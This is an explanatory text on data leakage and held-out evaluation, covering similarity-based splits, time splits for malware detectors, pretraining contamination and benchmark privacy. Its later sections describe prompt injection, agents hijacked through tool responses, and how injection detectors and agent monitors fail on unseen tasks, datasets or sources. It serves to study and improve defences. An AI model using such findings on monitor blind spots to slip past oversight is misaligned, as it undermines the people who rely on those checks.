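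Here sim(x, y) is the similarity of two entities, and the sizes are 1 unless x and y stand for clusters of entities. Dividing L by the total similarity of all pairs gives the *scaled leakage*, the share of that total that comes from pairs whose members are in different parts.

Suppose a dataset has four scam templates: two fake parcel notices with a similarity of 0.9, and two fake bank alerts with a similarity of 0.8. Each notice has a similarity of 0.1 to each alert, so the six pairwise similarities total 2.1. Putting one notice and one alert in each part gives L = 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.9, for a scaled leakage of 0.90. Putting both notices in one part and both alerts in the other gives L = 0.4, for a scaled leakage of 0.19.

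An earlier measure finds the most similar training entity for each test entity and averages those similarities. Joeres and colleagues call this incomplete because it ignores each test entity's similarity to other training entities, and ignores the validation set. But their own measure, scaled leakage, can miss isolated copies. Among 1,000 entities with an average similarity of 0.1, the pairwise similarities sum to 49,950, so one exact copy on the other side of the split adds only 0.002% to the scaled leakage. Evaluators should therefore check both measures.

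DataSAIL works in four steps:

1. It calculates the similarity of every pair of entities, or takes a table of similarities from the user.
2. It groups the entities into a fixed number of clusters, usually 50 in the published experiments.
3. It assigns each cluster to a part by solving an *integer program*, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers.
4. It puts every entity in the part that received its cluster.

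In the integer program, a(c, i) is 1 if cluster c goes to part i and 0 otherwise, and z(c, d) is 1 if clusters c and d go to different parts. The program minimises the sum of sim(c, d) × size(c) × size(d) × z(c, d), subject to these conditions:

- For each cluster, the values of a(c, i) add up to 1, so it goes to exactly one part.
- Each part receives at least (1 − ε) times its requested number of entities, where ε is a tolerance such as 0.1.
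- If the user asks for it, a similar condition keeps each class, such as toxic and harmless molecules, in proportion across the parts.
- z(c, d) is at least a(c, i) − a(d, i) for every part i.

The last condition forces z to be 1 when a pair is separated. If c is in the test set and d is not, the difference is 1 for the test set. If c and d are in the same set, every difference is zero, and minimising the sum sets z to zero. The condition on classes matters when similar entities tend to have the same label, because the program might otherwise put most of one class in the training set and most of another in the test set.

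Clustering is necessary because the full problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof uses minimum k-section, which is already known to be NP-hard. The task is to divide the nodes of a network into k equal groups while cutting as few links as possible. This becomes a DataSAIL problem if each node is an entity, linked nodes have a similarity of 1, all other pairs have a similarity of 0, and the parts must be exactly equal in size. L is then the number of links cut, so any method that always found the best DataSAIL split quickly would also solve minimum k-section quickly.

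The proof extends to datasets with classes by assigning the classes arbitrarily and setting their tolerance so high that the condition has no effect. For datasets with several types of entity, it copies each entity once for every type and makes the copies so similar that the best split never separates them. In practice, an integer program with 50 clusters is small enough to solve, but its best solution may not be the best split of the individual entities. On Tox21, a dataset of toxic and harmless molecules, results were good with about 50 clusters and did not improve with more than 150.

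The software has five modes, which its guide, DataSAIL's *Splits*, explains with a table of proteins and the small molecules that bind to them.

| Mode | What it keeps in the same part | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| R | Nothing (random split of records) | No |
| I1 | All records of the same entity, for one type of entity | No |
| I2 | All records of the same entity, for both types | Yes |
| S1 | All records of similar entities, for one type | No |
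| S2 | All records of similar entities, for both types | Yes |

I2 gives the fully inductive split described earlier, and S2 also keeps similar entities in the same part. Both discard records whose two entities fall in different parts.

Scaled leakage should be compared with that of a random split, which also scores below 1. If 80% of entities go to training and 10% each to validation and test, two random entities fall in different parts with probability 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.34. The random splits that come with MoleculeNet, a collection of chemistry datasets, score between 0.31 and 0.35. DataSAIL reduced the score to 0.14 on the FreeSolv dataset, but only to 0.30 on Lipophilicity. Some datasets may not divide into clearly separate groups.

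The similarity scores given earlier for the human protein dataset from Bernett and colleagues (0.3642 for the original split and 0.0465 for DataSAIL's) are scaled leakages from the 2026 addendum by Joeres and colleagues. Given the sizes of the three parts, a random assignment of proteins would score roughly 0.56 if each protein counts in proportion to its interactions, so the original split removed some similarity but left a good deal. The addendum does not include model scores, so it is unknown whether accuracy would fall on DataSAIL's split. DataSAIL also scores better partly because it minimises the measure used in the comparison. Even so, on another protein dataset, PINDER, its split scored worse (0.0140) than the dataset's purpose-built split (0.0068).

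### What similarity splits do to model scores

In 2025 experiments on chemical data, Joeres and colleagues found that performance generally dropped more on splits with less leakage. Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina later measured the effect in *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* (2026), using four models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a small molecule. They retrained each model for every split. The table shows AUROC.

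| Model | New enzymes | Dissimilar enzymes | New molecules | Dissimilar molecules | Both dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| ProSmith | 0.957 | 0.889 | 0.792 | 0.555 | 0.530 |
| FusionESP | 0.968 | 0.912 | 0.724 | 0.550 | 0.543 |
| OmniESI | 0.946 | 0.876 | 0.587 | 0.561 | 0.545 |

ProSmith scores 0.792 on new molecules but 0.555 on dissimilar ones, which means much of its apparent ability to handle new molecules depended on similar molecules in the training set. All four models' scores fell much less on dissimilar enzymes. The dataset has 12,010 enzymes but only 1,354 small molecules, so a split by enzyme leaves many of the same molecules in both the training and test sets. A developer who reported only that the test enzymes were new would make the models look far more general than they are.

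The S2 split discards records, but this doesn't explain the low scores in the last column. When Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues split only the remaining records in the original way, AUROC was between 0.892 and 0.944. The negative pairs may explain part of the low scores. For each true pair, the dataset's developers added three pairs in which a similar molecule replaced the real one, and assumed that these pairs did not react. Some of those labels may be wrong, and it is harder to tell a substrate from a similar molecule than from a random one. The results therefore don't show that the models would be useless at an easier screening task.

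### Splits by time

Splitting the data by date can provide new entities from a changed population without requiring a measure of similarity. The evaluator trains the system on records up to some date and tests it on later ones. Malware detection is the best-known example, because attackers keep writing new families of programs.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They retrained two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on different selections of these apps and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

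| Training and test data | Malware in both sets | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split (cross-validation) | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier | 10% | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Random split (cross-validation) | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Pendlebury and colleagues explain that cross-validation probably puts at least one member of every malware family in training, whereas a deployed detector will meet families that appeared after it was trained. The drop in performance over time almost disappears when 90% of the apps are malicious, but this doesn't show that the detector is robust, because labelling every app malicious would give an F1 of 0.95 on such a test set. The measured effect of time therefore also depends on the proportion of malicious apps.

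The pattern has persisted in Android data. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to 259,230 apps over five years and again found that performance could fall by up to 50%. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. With features such as permissions and code references, LightGBM had an average F1 of 91.6% when the training and test apps came from the same period. This fell to 40.3% on apps from somewhat later years and 35.7% after a longer gap, with large variation around both averages.

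AUROC fell much less, from 0.984 to 0.823 and 0.840. The detector could still rank malware above harmless apps fairly well, so much of the loss in F1 may come from a threshold that no longer suited the data. A developer might recover some of the lost F1 by choosing a new threshold, without retraining the detector on new malware.

Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows and PDF malware than in Android malware. In *EXE-Bench* (2026), the performance of the six best Windows malware detectors fluctuated between periods instead of steadily declining. In *AsmRAG* (2026), F1 fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points between the first and last quarters of a test set that ran from June 2023 to December 2024. That comparison leaves out any loss between training and the first quarter.

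Scores can drop on later data for reasons other than new entities. In *AndroTruth* (2025), the later test samples came only from malware families that were also in training, yet scores fell sharply. Known families had changed, and training data were sometimes scarce. Later entities can also be near-copies of earlier ones. Splitting the protein complexes by the date they entered the database still left 61% of test interactions with a near-duplicate in training. According to DataSAIL's *Other Initiatives*, a time-based split of PLINDER, a dataset of proteins and the small molecules that bind to them, had a scaled leakage of 0.3682, compared with 0.0678 for a split based on similarity.

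*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) compares several held-out units for systems that identify the app or service behind encrypted internet traffic. On one dataset, CESNET-QUIC22, the average F1 across classes barely changed between a random split (0.7805) and a split by time (0.7811), but holding out servers lowered it by 0.192. On a second dataset, recorded over five months, a classifier called AppScanner scored 0.996 with a random split, 0.640 when no recording session was in both the training and test sets, and 0.255 with a split by time. The effect of splitting by time differed between the datasets, so an evaluator can't tell in advance which split will be hardest.

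A split by time also requires data that cover a long enough period. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift "no matter how it is split". An evaluator with only a snapshot has to find a different population, such as patients at another hospital or attacks from another source.

### Are maximally dissimilar test sets too hard?

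DataSAIL searches for a split with as little similarity as possible between training and test entities, but the entities in real use may never differ that much from the training entities. Joeres and colleagues, who developed DataSAIL, write that their splits give "overly pessimistic results" if future entities will resemble the training entities. Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues likewise note that drug developers sometimes screen molecules from the same pool as the training data. In those cases, the similarity that DataSAIL removes is not leakage, because it will also be present when the model is used.

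The split also removes whole clusters from training, although a developer would normally train the final system on all the data. If fake bank alerts are in the test set, the score measures how well a detector handles them without having seen any, but the deployed detector will have seen many. The score is therefore a poor estimate of how well the deployed detector will handle bank alerts, though it may be a reasonable estimate for a kind of scam that nobody has recorded yet.

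Whether such a test is harder than any real use depends on the field. In the Android results, which come from real later apps, one detector's F1 was 0.32, compared with 0.83 on a random split. The changes for Windows malware were much smaller. A similarity split that halved a detector's score would be closer to the Android results than to the Windows ones.

The usual way to settle this is to estimate how similar future entities will be to those in training, then report performance at several levels of similarity. Suppose a detector catches 95% of scams that resemble known templates and 55% of those that don't. If 80% of future scams resemble known ones, it will catch 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55%, or 87%. A random split would give a figure near 95% if almost every test scam resembled one in training, and a maximally dissimilar split would give 55%. Forecasting the 87% requires both rates and the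 expected mix. In security that mix is hard to predict, because attackers who learn that the detector catches familiar templates have a reason to write unfamiliar ones, which makes the 55% more relevant after deployment.

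## How can you tell that an entity is new to a pretrained model?

An evaluator can keep a scam template out of a detector's training set, but the language model inside the detector may already have been trained on text about that scam. Language models are first trained on a very large collection of text (*pretraining*). Developers then train them further on a smaller dataset for a particular task (*fine-tuning*). The evaluator can usually choose the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. If a held-out entity occurs in the pretraining data, the split is inductive for the fine-tuning data but transductive for the system as a whole. In the last example, 55% would be too high a forecast for brand-new scams if the pretraining data included a consumer-advice site that described some of the test scams.

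### Link predictors that have read Wikipedia

For example, KEPLER computes an entity's vector from a written description, in this case the opening section of the entity's English Wikipedia page. Wang and colleagues tested it on an inductive split of Wikidata5M, in which none of the 7,475 test entities is among the 4.6 million training entities. But KEPLER starts from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and continues to train on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia while it learns the facts in the graph. It has therefore almost certainly been trained on many of the test entities' pages, including sentences that state the facts it has to predict.

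Reading the pages alone did not produce a good score. A version of RoBERTa with the extra Wikipedia training but no graph training put the correct answer in the top ten for 13.0% of the inductive questions, compared with 71.9% for the main version of KEPLER. A version trained on the graph without the extra text training scored 40.7%. The text training also preserves the model's general command of language, so the difference between 40.7% and 71.9% doesn't isolate the effect of having read about the test entities. Comparing the inductive score with the transductive score (24.4%) doesn't isolate it either, because in the transductive test the model ranked 4.6 million candidates instead of 7,475.

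Whether this exposure counts as leakage depends on how the model will be used. If it will fill gaps in Wikidata about people who already have Wikipedia pages, its pretraining data will include those pages in deployment, just as in the test. The test score is probably too high if the model will handle films that have not been made yet.

### Four remedies

Evaluators have four main ways to find or make entities that a pretrained model has not met.

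| Remedy | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities created after the training cutoff | The entity did not exist when the main body of training text was collected | Early announcements, or later rounds of training | The evaluator needs new entities for each new model |
| Invented entities | No text described the entity before the evaluator invented it | Later models may train on the published test | Realistic inventions take work |
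| Renamed or masked entities | The name no longer leads to stored facts | Other details may identify the entity | Odd names can lower scores by themselves |
| Private test set | The test records are not public | The entities in them may be familiar | Outsiders cannot check the test for errors |

### Entities created after the training cutoff

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date at which its training text nominally ends, so anything that came into existence later should be new to it. *AgREE* (2025) applies this to link prediction. It uses DeepSeek-V3, which has a July 2024 cutoff, and its test set has 3,664 facts about 332 Wikidata entities with inception dates between 1 January and 1 May 2025.

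However, text may mention an entity before its inception date. A film released in February 2025 may have had press coverage of its director and cast long before July 2024. An evaluator could reduce this problem by searching for the earliest page that mentions each entity.

Knowledge cutoffs are also imprecise. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), which evaluates an AI system on International Physics Olympiad problems, notes that "knowledge cutoff" has no public definition. Most people take it to mean the last day on which developers collected pretraining text, but developers can add later material in further training. On this view, contamination is possible whenever the test came out before the model did. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) raises the same problem for benchmarks that keep adding recent questions. It is therefore safer to compare the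 entity's first public appearance with the model's release date.

*ResearchBench* (2025) tests language models on three tasks drawn from scientific papers published in 2024, such as ranking research hypotheses. To check whether distance from the training cutoff affected the scores, the evaluators repeated all three tasks using only papers published after July 2024. The scores were very close to those on the full set, and the evaluators concluded that their method avoids contamination.

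The comparison supports this only for some models. Both sets postdate GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023, so it should score about the same on both, as would a model trained on papers from all of 2024. Only a model whose training text ends partway through the year should show a gap. Even then, the comparison would understate the difference between earlier and later papers, because the full set includes the later ones. If they make up half of it, a true difference of ten points would appear as five.

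### Invented and renamed entities

An evaluator who doesn't want to wait for new entities can invent them. But if a model then fails, it may be because the task is too hard or because the model lacks background knowledge that it would normally have. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, separated these explanations by building the same world twice, once with real names and once with invented ones:

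1. They sampled a connected set of facts from Wikidata.
2. They renamed the people, places and organisations and altered the dates. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale.
3. A language model wrote pages from the renamed facts.
4. They put the real names back to produce a matching second set of pages.

Each version has 6,290 pages and the same links between them. Gu and colleagues define the *knowledge advantage gap* as the score with real names minus the score with invented ones. They measured it for six models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Kimi K2.

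In one task, models answered questions that combine several facts, such as "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" Answers were scored by F1, based on the words they shared with the correct answer. Without documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 with real names and about zero with invented ones. The gap comes from what the models remembered from pretraining, since they could not know where an invented person was born without being told.

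When the models received ten pages that included all the ones they needed, the gap disappeared or reversed. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts can interfere with a model's use of the text it is given. When the models had to search for the pages, the gap returned. With a single search, it was 4.0 points wider than without documents for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 points wider for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models alternated between searching and reasoning, it was narrower than without documents, by 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively. The search system, which also used a language model, found fewer of the right pages in the invented world, which seems to explain most of the remaining difference.

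In a second task, the models had to get from one page to another by clicking links. When they could see only the links, their success rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher with real names. Showing them the text of each page narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. One model, looking for Brussels, reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to related pages, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. GPT-5-mini used outside knowledge of this kind in 48% of its steps when it could see only the links.

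Exposure in pretraining therefore helped most when the input left out information the model could recall. A detector that reads a whole scam message resembles the models that received all the pages they needed, so it may gain less from having the scam in its pretraining data. This is only an analogy, since neither task involved detecting attacks.

The invented world also keeps the structure of the real one, so a model might in principle recognise Geoffrey Hinton from Caleb Ardent's career. Gu and colleagues found no sign of this in the link-clicking task, where the models never mentioned entities from outside the invented world. Worlds generated from scratch avoid this problem, but Gu and colleagues think earlier ones, such as PhantomWiki, tend to be narrower or simpler than real text. Once later models can train on either kind of world, its entities are no longer guaranteed to be new to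 them. Gu and colleagues' process is automatic, so an evaluator can generate a new world for each new model.

### What renaming does to the model

If a score falls after renaming, the model may have lost access to remembered facts, or it may handle the new names badly. Sakai, Kamigaito and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these two causes in *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?* They kept the links in three knowledge graphs unchanged and altered the text in several ways. They shuffled the names among the entities in one version, replaced the names with random strings of letters in another, and replaced the descriptions as well in a third.

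They trained each model twice on every version, once from its pretrained weights and once from random weights. A model that starts from random weights has no earlier knowledge of the entities that renaming could hide. On the original data, the pretrained models always did better. On Wikidata5M, their advantage was large only when both the names and the descriptions were intact, which suggests that much of it came from knowledge of particular entities.

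But if a model has to write out the name of its answer, a low score after renaming doesn't show that its original score came from memory. A random string is an unnatural thing for a language model to write. With the renamed entities, KGT5, which writes out its answers, learned poorly from its pretrained weights, even with plenty of training, and learned better from random weights. Models that only had to score candidates were less sensitive to the strings. Realistic invented names like those in SynthWorlds should cause less trouble.

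The test entities in this study all occur in the training graph, so the study measures exposure to the missing facts, not to new entities. The models are also much older and smaller than current ones. Sakai and colleagues recommend avoiding pretrained weights when testing inference about unknown links. That would remove exposure, but also the general reading ability that a deployed system depends on, so we would learn little about that system.

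### Private test sets

Evaluators can keep test records private so that developers can't train on the answers, and publish a matched set to look for signs that developers have trained on the published ones. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) did both in *MCP-Atlas*, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in which an AI agent must use real software tools, 220 in all, through a standard interface called the Model Context Protocol. They split the tasks at random into a public half, released with the expected answers and example solutions, and a private half.

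For 20 models, the public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points. The average was +8.4 for OpenAI's models, +5.2 for Google's, +4.8 for Anthropic's and +3.8 for open-source models. Only Kimi K2.5 did better on the private half. Bandi and colleagues treat these gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof that any model had memorised the tasks.

Chance may explain some of the gaps. If a model passes 70% of tasks, the difference between its scores on two random halves of 500 tasks each has a margin of error of nearly six points in either direction. The largest gaps exceed this, but all the models were tested on the same tasks. If the public half happened to be five points easier, every model would tend to show a gap of about five points, so 19 models with higher public scores are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

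The gap differs between developers, which an easier public half would not explain. But models from the same developer may share strengths that suit the tasks in one half, and Bandi and colleagues note that the groups are small and uneven. They also report that using a different AI model to grade the answers changes a model's overall score by 2.1 to 4.6 points.

A better test would use models whose training ended before the public release. Their gap can't come from exposure to the released tasks, so it estimates the difference in difficulty between the halves. If earlier models averaged a gap of +4 points and a later model had a gap of +9, the extra 5 points would be stronger evidence of exposure, though still subject to sampling error.

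The score on the private half mostly measures performance on new tasks with familiar tools, so the split is not inductive with respect to tools. The tasks need 4.1 tools on average, so a typical tool is needed in about 19 of the 1,000 tasks and almost certainly occurs in both halves.

Private benchmarks also don't stay private indefinitely. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even access-controlled benchmarks can enter training indirectly, for example when developers train one model on the outputs of another. If evaluators test a model through its developer's servers, the developer also receives the questions. A contract or a secure computing arrangement can limit what the developer does with them, but outside researchers usually can't verify this.

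### Checking a released detector against its benchmark

If developers publish their training data, an evaluator can search it for the test records. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) did this for detectors of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text such as an email or a web page so that an AI agent will follow them. One of these detectors, PIGuard, had done well in a 2025 Mozilla.ai comparison that used emails and tables from the BIPIA benchmark.

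BIPIA divides its attack texts, which evaluators insert into ordinary documents, into a training half and a test half. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for the first 80 characters of every attack and the first 120 characters of every clean document, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalisation.

| Part of BIPIA | Found in PIGuard's training data |
|---|---|
| Text attacks, training half | 65 of 75 |
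| Code attacks, training half | 6 of 50 |
| Text and code attacks, test half | 0 of 125 |
| Clean emails | 31% |
| Clean code documents | 22% |
| Clean tables | 0.3% |

PIGuard had trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Liu set PIGuard's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It then caught 97.9% of attacks from both halves combined and 95.1% of those from the unseen half. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, it caught 2.1%.

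Removing the attacks that PIGuard had trained on lowered its score by less than three points. Liu explains that the drop was small because both halves of BIPIA come from the same generator and evaluators insert them into the same kinds of document. The test attacks are new strings drawn from the same population as the training attacks. Some of the clean documents may also have been familiar to PIGuard, because restricting the test to unseen attacks does not remove the emails and code that appear in its training data.

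A second comparison shows that exposure to an attack's text doesn't always help. PIGuard's training data contain 53 of the 62 attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the product names returned by a simulated shop's database. PIGuard caught 52.1% of cases using the 53 attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of cases using the other nine. Nine unseen attacks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from exposure, but there is no sign of a large one. The relevant unit to hold out here may be the form of the input rather than the attack text.

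Exact matching gives a lower bound on overlap because it misses paraphrases and attacks made from the same template. Liu's search also covers only the detector's training data, not the pretraining text of the language model the detector is built on. Only two of the 15 detectors in the study had enough published information to allow even that search.

For a general-purpose language model used as a detector, Liu relied on dates instead. Llama 3.1 8B's training data end in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo was released. The model caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo attacks at the same 1% false-alarm rate, and Liu says this result cannot come from memorising the benchmark. However, Meta released the model in July 2024, shortly after AgentDojo appeared, so under the stricter test, which uses the model's release date, memorisation is very unlikely but not impossible.

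### What can be claimed when the pretraining data are undisclosed

Evaluators can often show that a model saw a test entity in training, but finding no evidence of this doesn't show that the entity is new. A simple check is to ask the model for facts about the entity without supplying any documents. Gu and colleagues give the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 question set meant to require the reference text. Llama 3.3 70B now has an F1 above 26% without that text. A score of zero would be weaker evidence that the entities were new, since a model may recognise an entity that it cannot describe.

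Contamination tests can also flag a model directly. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) excluded four of its 14 candidate models after detecting contamination. The other ten passed the check, but their training data could still be contaminated.

Without the pretraining data, an inductive score may not even set a useful minimum for performance on new entities. Suppose a share p of the test records involves entities that the model met in pretraining. Let a be its accuracy on those records and b its accuracy on the rest. The overall score is

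S = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Since a cannot exceed 1, b must be at least (S − p)/(1 − p). If S is 90% and p is 10%, accuracy on new entities is at least 89%. If p is 50%, the minimum is 80%, and if p is 90%, it is zero. Without an upper limit on p, an evaluator can't rule out zero accuracy on new entities. But b may be much higher than the minimum, and a paired test like SynthWorlds can help estimate it.

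An evaluator can make the strongest claim that entities are new to a model by creating them after the model's weights are fixed. If a company downloads a model's weights in March and invents its test tools in April, those tools can't have been in the pretraining data, although they may resemble tools that were. If the entities are older than the model, the company can say that they are absent from its own fine-tuning data, but it can't rule out that they were in the pretraining data.

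## How much do safety detectors lose on new tasks, tools and data sources?

An evaluator without access to the pretraining data can still keep an entity out of a detector's own training data and measure how much worse the detector does on it. Several studies did this in 2026. Some losses were too small to distinguish from zero, while others left the detector no better than chance. The loss depended on the kind of entity held out and the information the detector used.

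Some of these detectors check whether a prompt is malicious, for instance because it contains a prompt injection. Others monitor *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools such as an email program or a web browser. Malicious instructions can hijack an agent so that it pursues an attacker's goal instead of the user's. These monitors read the record of a session, which lists the tools the agent called, the arguments (inputs) it gave them and the responses they returned, and label the session as attacked or benign.

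Datasets of prompts and of agent sessions both contain entities that recur. A prompt comes from a particular source dataset, and a malicious one usually belongs to a family of similar attacks. A session involves a task, one or more tools and the AI model that runs the agent. The same task may occur in dozens of sessions, so a random split puts some sessions from almost every task in the training set.

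### Held-out tasks

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested detectors on RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 4,402 sessions, 80 tasks and 34 tools. One version of the detector received only *metadata* about each call: the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments and the length of the response. Another received *content features*, computed by a small language model from the text of the arguments and responses. Zavrak first split the sessions at random, then split them again so that all sessions for each task were on the same side of the split. The table shows AUROC.

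| Features | Random split | Tasks kept apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

Zavrak attributes the loss to task memorisation. Different tasks use different sets of tools, so a detector can identify the task from the tool names. It may then rely on how often attacks occur in that task's sessions (similar to the label frequencies of proteins) or on what a benign session for that task usually looks like. Zavrak did not test which of these the detectors used.

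The metadata give a detector little else to learn, because the attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change the text that tools receive or return and seldom change which tools the agent calls. Content features capture the changes to the text directly, and some of what the detector learns from them carries over to new tasks.

The size of the metadata loss is uncertain. Each test set contained 16 tasks, a fifth of the total, and the metadata score had a standard deviation of 0.106 across three splits. Zavrak also reports the same 0.640 for two different network designs in different tables, so the results being compared, 0.640 and 0.898, may differ in network as well as split.

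The loss also depends on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.975 on held-out tasks with the content features. The maximum AUROC is 1, so XGBoost lost at most 0.025 compared with a random split. But every attacked session in RAS-Eval came from one AI model, while the benign sessions came from eight. A detector that reads content may rely partly on that model's style, and holding out tasks doesn't remove this cue.

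### Held-out datasets

Developers usually train a prompt detector on several public datasets combined, because each dataset covers only a few kinds of attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how well a detector performs on a dataset left out of its training data. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious.

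His main detector was a *linear probe*, a logistic regression applied to a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. In *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, he trained the probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. He merged two closely related datasets, so there were 17 rounds.

| Language model | Cross-validation AUROC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUROC |
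|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The Llama probe scored 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets supply. Testing on these sets was therefore no better than cross-validation at detecting the loss on new data sources, because each set's prompts came from the same source as the training prompts.

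Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts or only benign ones, so a probe can label a prompt by recognising its source instead of detecting an attack. For example, it can label an email benign because it comes from the Enron collection. On five datasets with a substantial share of both classes, accuracy was still 12.5 percentage points lower when the dataset was held out.

The difference between 0.996 and 0.912 may partly reflect how Fomin calculated AUROC. Because many of the datasets have only one class, he pooled scores from 17 separately trained probes, which may not share a scale. He also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all benign, were exact duplicates across datasets. The probes had therefore already seen some of the held-out prompts in training, which would make the held-out score slightly too high.

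The loss in accuracy varied widely between datasets. The Llama probe's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on the jayavibhav dataset and from 97.9% to 96.7% on safeguard, although the two figures in each pair come from partly different samples. When InjecAgent, which consists entirely of attacks delivered through tool responses, was held out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

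Holding out one dataset can still leave a similar one in the training data. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful help. Accuracy on such requests was 71.1% when Fomin held out one dataset at a time and 44.6% when he held out the whole category. For jailbreaks and for attacks hidden in outside content, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy by one point or less.

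### Features that depend on one dataset

To see what the probe had learned, Fomin trained another version on features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. The features are meant to correspond to recognisable concepts. He then checked whether the probe's weight on each feature persisted when a dataset was removed.

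Let w_j be the weight on feature j when the probe trains on everything, and let w_j(−i) be the weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's *retention* is

r_j = the smallest value of w_j(−i) / w_j over all datasets i.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, and leaving out each of three datasets in turn changes it to 1.9, 2.1 and 0.2. Dividing these by the original weight gives 0.95, 1.05 and 0.10. Retention is the lowest of these ratios, 0.10, so nearly all of the feature's weight depends on the third dataset. Negative retention means that the weight changed sign.

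Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 were for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it ranges from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in tables, a feature that correctly detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. Retention measures how much a feature depends on one dataset, but the evaluator still has to find out why it does.

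When Fomin deleted the 14 shortcut features, pooled AUROC fell by only 0.001, because other features carried similar information. He therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing.

He also trained a classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. It was right for 96.6% of prompts when given the autoencoder features and 89.1% when given the raw activations. Always naming the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. The information needed for a dataset shortcut is therefore easily available to the probe, but this result alone doesn't show that the probe uses it.

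If the information that identifies a dataset were separate from the information used to detect an attack, a developer could remove the first and keep the second. Fomin tried this by removing the 16 directions in the activations (weighted combinations of them) that best identified the dataset. The held-out score fell by 1.75 percentage points, compared with 0.02 when he removed 16 random directions. Performance on individual datasets changed much more, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email attacks, and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The two kinds of information therefore appear to overlap.

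None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried came close to closing the gap.

| Remedy | Change in held-out score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delete shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |
| Train against an opponent that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Reduce the influence of large datasets, moderately | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
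| Reduce the influence of large datasets, strongly | −1.0 |
| Remove directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |

Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, and his results come from simple probes, so the results don't rule out an effective remedy, such as training on a much wider range of sources.

### False alarms on unfamiliar sources

A lower score on a new source can mean more missed attacks or more false alarms. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately for detectors of malicious *Skills*. A Skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. They collected 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign Skills from 13 public sources and grouped the malicious ones by structural similarity into 4,588 families.

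Their strongest detector was a support vector machine that classifies a Skill by the words in its instructions. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for malicious Skills and the F1 for benign ones.

| Split | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.932 |
| Malicious families kept apart | 0.916 |
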